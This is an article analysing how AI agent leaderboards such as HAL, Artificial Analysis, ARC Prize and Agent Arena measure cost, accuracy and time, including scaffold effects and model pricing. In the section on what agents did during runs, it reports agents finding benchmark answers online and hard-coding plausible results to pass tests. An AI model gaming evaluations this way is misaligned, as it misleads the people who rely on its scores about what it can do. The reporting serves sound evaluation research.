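HAL draws its frontier as a convex hull that starts at zero cost and zero accuracy, since a user can always choose not to use an agent. This makes it stricter than an ordinary frontier, which always includes the cheapest agent, however often it fails. The first agent on HAL's frontier after the starting point is the one with the lowest cost per correct answer, and any cheaper agent is excluded.

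The frontiers for tokens and dollars contain different models. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier in three of the eight benchmarks it ran on, but on the dollar frontier in only one, as its input tokens cost 12 times as much as GPT-5's. The dollar frontier can also change without new tests, because prices change. The price of OpenAI's o3, for instance, had fallen by 80% since its release.

### How much the scaffold matters

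On Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on websites, GPT-5 with a scaffold called SeeAct cost $171. Claude Sonnet 4 with another, Browser-Use, cost $1,577, over nine times as much, and scored two points lower. This comparison changes the model and the scaffold at once. HAL's other results separate the two:

| Model | SeeAct | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium effort | 42%, $171 | 32%, $736 |
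| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37%, $246 | 40%, $1,577 |
| o3, medium effort | 39%, $259 | 29%, $372 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27%, $5 | 29%, $18 |

Changing only the scaffold multiplied the cost by 1.4 to 6.4 and also changed the ranking. GPT-5 was five points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 with SeeAct but eight points behind with Browser-Use. A leaderboard that gives every model the same scaffold may therefore favor the models that suit that scaffold.

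Kapoor and colleagues also compared scaffolds that were each written for a single benchmark with a general-purpose scaffold of their own. The specialized scaffolds were more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a set of software repairs. The general scaffold cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons. That count may overstate its cost advantage, because HAL's cost figures used the full price for text that SWE-Agent, the specialized repair scaffold, had read from the cache at a discount.

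The advantage of specialized scaffolds hasn't lasted. According to the website of Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% on CORE-Bench for $87 with Claude Code, a general coding agent, far better than it did with the benchmark's own scaffold. Checking the marking by hand raised the score to 95.5%, and the team declared the benchmark solved. The best result with the specialized scaffold is 51.1%, by Claude Opus 4.1 for $412.

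An elaborate scaffold can also add cost with no visible benefit. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, o3 with tools solved 9.2% of the problems for $111. The smaller o4-mini, without tools, solved the same share in a single attempt for $1.74.

### Effort, repeats and time in HAL

In 21 of 36 comparisons, raising a model's reasoning effort didn't improve its accuracy. The paper's abstract says higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 cases include ties. Even if none were ties, a split of 21 to 15 could easily occur by chance if effort made no difference. "High" effort for Anthropic's models also meant a budget of only 4,096 thinking tokens, so the results don't apply to much larger thinking budgets. The results are good evidence that paying for more effort isn't reliably worthwhile for agents, but weak evidence that it lowers accuracy.

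HAL ran most combinations only once because of the cost. One set of software repairs had 50 tasks, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. Many small differences on the leaderboard are therefore uncertain, including some that determine which models are on the frontier. Kapoor and colleagues also skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, where they expected it to cost about $20,000, so the frontier there lacks what would have been its most expensive model.

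The HAL leaderboard doesn't report how long agents take. HAL runs hundreds of virtual machines at once, which reduces weeks of testing to hours. But the recorded times include delays from starting the machines, network traffic and the providers' limits on requests, which an ordinary user wouldn't experience. Reliable times would require running tasks one after another. Kapoor and colleagues plan to do this for a small sample, which would be enough to distinguish an agent that takes two minutes from one that takes twenty.

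### What the agents did during the runs

HAL keeps a record of every model call, as DolphinBench does for memory systems. Kapoor and colleagues had GPT-5 search these records for behavior such as taking shortcuts or breaking instructions. People checked samples of what GPT-5 flagged and agreed with it in 87% to 100% of cases, but the researchers didn't measure how many cases it missed.

Some agents got answers without doing the work. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, an agent found the benchmark's answers online. On the scientific benchmarks, agents sometimes wrote a plausible result directly into their code to pass the tests. These shortcuts can both raise accuracy and lower cost, making an agent look more efficient.

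Wrong answers also differed in how much harm they would do. In flight-booking tasks, some agents paid with the wrong credit card. On a benchmark, such an agent scores zero, the same as one that declines to answer. The net-value formula from earlier assumes the same loss L for every mistake, so a company that lets an agent spend money needs to estimate L separately for each kind of mistake.

Other failures had little to do with the model. On three benchmarks, between 40% and 56% of failed runs hit an obstacle such as a crashed browser, a missing file or a CAPTCHA. On AssistantBench, only 2% of successful runs hit one. A better environment might therefore raise scores without changing the model, though some of the failed runs would probably have failed anyway.

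The search also showed that the official scaffold for TAU-bench, the customer-service benchmark, included worked examples taken from the test. The accuracy and cost figures had not revealed this. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard all their runs with the scaffold, on which they had already spent about $1,000.

HAL now lists 26,597 runs, but the team has stopped adding new models while it works on measuring reliability. The leaderboard is still useful for studying scaffolds and frontiers, but it can't help anyone choose among the models of late 2026.

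### Three ways to price a task

Three other leaderboards still cover new models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and the services that sell them, combines nine sets of tasks into an "Intelligence Index". The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, uses puzzles and games that people can solve without training. Agent Arena is a public service where people give agents their own tasks. The table follows Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the testing policy of ARC Prize, and the announcement of cost figures by Arena, the company behind Agent Arena:

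| | Artificial Analysis | ARC Prize | Agent Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The same nine sets for all models | The same private puzzles or games | Whatever users ask for |
| Quality | Weighted index | Benchmark score | "Net improvement" score |
| Cost | Average per task, with cache discounts | List price | Price per task in real sessions |
| Time | Estimated from output tokens | Not part of the main chart | Not reported |
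| Repeats | 1 to 5 per task | 1 | Many different sessions |

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) began to report cost, time and output tokens per task. At first it divided the index total by the number of tasks, but it now gives a weighted average. The current index has 5,156 tasks, and 3,000 of them are short factual questions that count for only 15% of the score, so a simple average would mostly reflect the cost of those questions. A user with long programming jobs would pay far more.

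The cost figures use the providers' own token counts, so they include differences between tokenizers. For caching, Artificial Analysis applies the discount a model typically gets in live measurements, not the one it got during the test. This is closer to what an ordinary customer pays, but a model's cost figure can change without a new run.

Time per task is the number of output tokens divided by the speed at which the service delivers them. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* defines that speed to include the wait for the first token. But the estimate leaves out the time an agent spends running programs or waiting for tools. Some of the tests allow a single command to run for two hours, so a user could wait much longer than the estimate.

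ARC Prize uses public list prices and plots a model's score against its cost, with a line joining the results at different effort levels. Any task that a model doesn't finish counts as wrong. Its policy limits each run to $10,000, and the chart on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* is supposed to include only systems below that limit. This holds every model to the same maximum, but it also hides what models could achieve with more money. However, ARC Prize has published results that cost several times the limit.

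Agent Arena has no fixed tasks, so it needs a rule for where each one ends. If a user asks for a violin arrangement and spends four messages correcting it, the request and corrections count as one task. Agent Arena counts only the first three tasks in each session, because an agent rereads the earlier conversation and later tasks cost more. Suppose the first task costs one unit, the second two, the third three, and so on. A model whose users leave after three tasks averages 2 units per task, while one whose users stay for ten averages 5.5. Without the limit, the second model would look almost three times as expensive because people kept using it.

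The limit makes the comparison fairer but understates the cost for people who have long sessions. Arena also shows separate frontiers for cheap, typical and expensive tasks, using the 25th, 50th and 95th percentiles of cost. These frontiers help users whose individual tasks are large, but they still leave out the cost of the fourth and later tasks.

None of the three main cost figures is a cost per correct answer. Artificial Analysis and ARC Prize include the cost of failed tasks but divide by all tasks, and Agent Arena often has no correct answer to check against. Dividing cost by the Intelligence Index wouldn't give a meaningful price either, because part of the index comes from judges comparing two pieces of work rather than from a count of correct answers.

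### Equal conditions or each model's best conditions

HELM gave every model the same prompt, but this principle is harder to apply to agents. Artificial Analysis uses the same instructions and scaffold for every model on a given test, and lets reasoning models write as much as their developers allow. That makes the results comparable, but HAL's results with two web scaffolds suggest that a different scaffold could change how some models rank.

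ARC Prize faced this problem with ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. Its standard interface lets a model carry written notes from one step to the next. OpenAI's service can also preserve a model's hidden reasoning between steps and condense long histories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI argued that its GPT-5.6 Sol would have beaten Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with such features turned on. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general features that all customers can use "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", but scaffolds designed for the benchmark were still not allowed.

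ARC Prize now tests models both ways. These are the results for GPT-6 Astra from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Standard interface | With OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
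| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Every run with OpenAI's features scored higher and cost less than every run without them. The right-hand column is more relevant to a company that plans to buy the model, since it can turn on the same features. The standard interface is better for comparing how well models from different companies perform with identical tools, but it is very misleading about what Astra can do for a customer.

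The highest effort level cost the least in both columns, and with the standard interface no other level scored higher. This is probably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer steps, and each step costs money. Users who turn effort down to save money could therefore pay more, as Sun and colleagues found for GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning. ARC Prize ran each setting only once, so the differences among the six scores on the right are too small to rank the levels.

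ARC-AGI-3 also counts how many actions a model takes, which measures how much experience it needs to learn a game. With OpenAI's features and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. An agent that thinks for a long time before each action could do well on this measure and still be expensive, so action counts don't replace the dollar figures.

Even with identical settings, a leaderboard may not be testing the same model each time. Kapoor and colleagues found that Together AI, a company that hosts open models, had switched to a newer version of DeepSeek R1 under the same name on the day the new version was released. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many hosts, could by default send one request to a copy with 4-bit weights and the next to a copy with 8-bit weights. Some agents also failed without an error message when they hit a provider's request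 limit, and the test scored these failures as wrong answers. Artificial Analysis reduces this problem by retrying a failed request up to 30 times.

### How the latest results look

The first figures for cost per task, from June 2026, show how much the last few points on the Intelligence Index cost:

| Model | Index | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $3.25 | — |
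| Claude Opus 4.8, max effort | 56 | $1.78 | 6.4 min |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 55 | $0.99 | 3.7 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46 | — | 1.6 min |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, max effort | 44 | $0.04 | — |

Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than GPT-5.5 and cost 80% more. DeepSeek scored 11 points lower than GPT-5.5 at about a twenty-fifth of the cost. How much those 11 points matter depends on the work, because the index averages scores from tasks as different as writing business reports and solving physics problems. For a team that only needs programming, the programming scores are more useful than the average.

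Smaller models didn't always save money or time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 13.5 minutes per task at maximum effort, more than twice as long as the larger Opus 4.8, because it generated more tokens. Its successor used about 40% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6. At its regular price, the successor would cost more per task than Opus 4.8 and score lower, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026). This is another case of the price reversal that Chen and colleagues measured.

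The frontier moves quickly. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol came within one point of Claude Fable 5 and cost $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. Three other models released within about a week matched or undercut GLM-5.2's cost of $0.32. So a team that chose a model in June could have been overpaying by August.

By November, Claude Fable 5.2 held the top three places on the index at its three highest effort levels, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon. GPT-6 Luna at low effort was the fastest, at 0.6 minutes per task. K2 Horizon and Command A+ were listed at $0.00, presumably because someone was offering them for free. A price of zero puts a model on the frontier however weak it is, and is a poor guide to what the model would cost a company that had to pay for the hardware.

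These scores can't be compared with those from June. Artificial Analysis used nine versions of the index between January and November 2026, and by the end of October it had removed the test with the largest weight in June, a set of office tasks. Frequent changes keep the tests difficult enough to separate the best models, but they make it hard to track progress or check old claims about value for money.

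ARC Prize has kept its benchmarks stable, and the best models now score close to 100% on them. In July, the record on ARC-AGI-3 was 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). By November 17, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. On the oldest benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, all three score 98.5%. Accuracy no longer distinguishes these models, so cost is now the more informative measure.

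Cost also changes how older results compare with newer ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the foundation's 2025 competition solved 24% of the tasks in ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per task. GPT-6.2 now scores 95.8% on that benchmark. A specialized system with a low score may still be on the frontier if it is cheap enough, although few users would want one that fails about three-quarters of its tasks.

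Agent Arena's rankings, based on over 1.7 million sessions, vary with the kind of work. Among the models of mid-2026, Claude Opus 5 at high effort was first both overall and for office work. GPT-5.6 Sol led for programming, and Opus 5 at maximum effort led for general conversation and research. The older Claude Opus 4.7 was eighth overall but third for conversation. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, two of the cheaper models, did fairly well at programming but dropped more than twenty places for conversation, so whether either is good value depends on the task.
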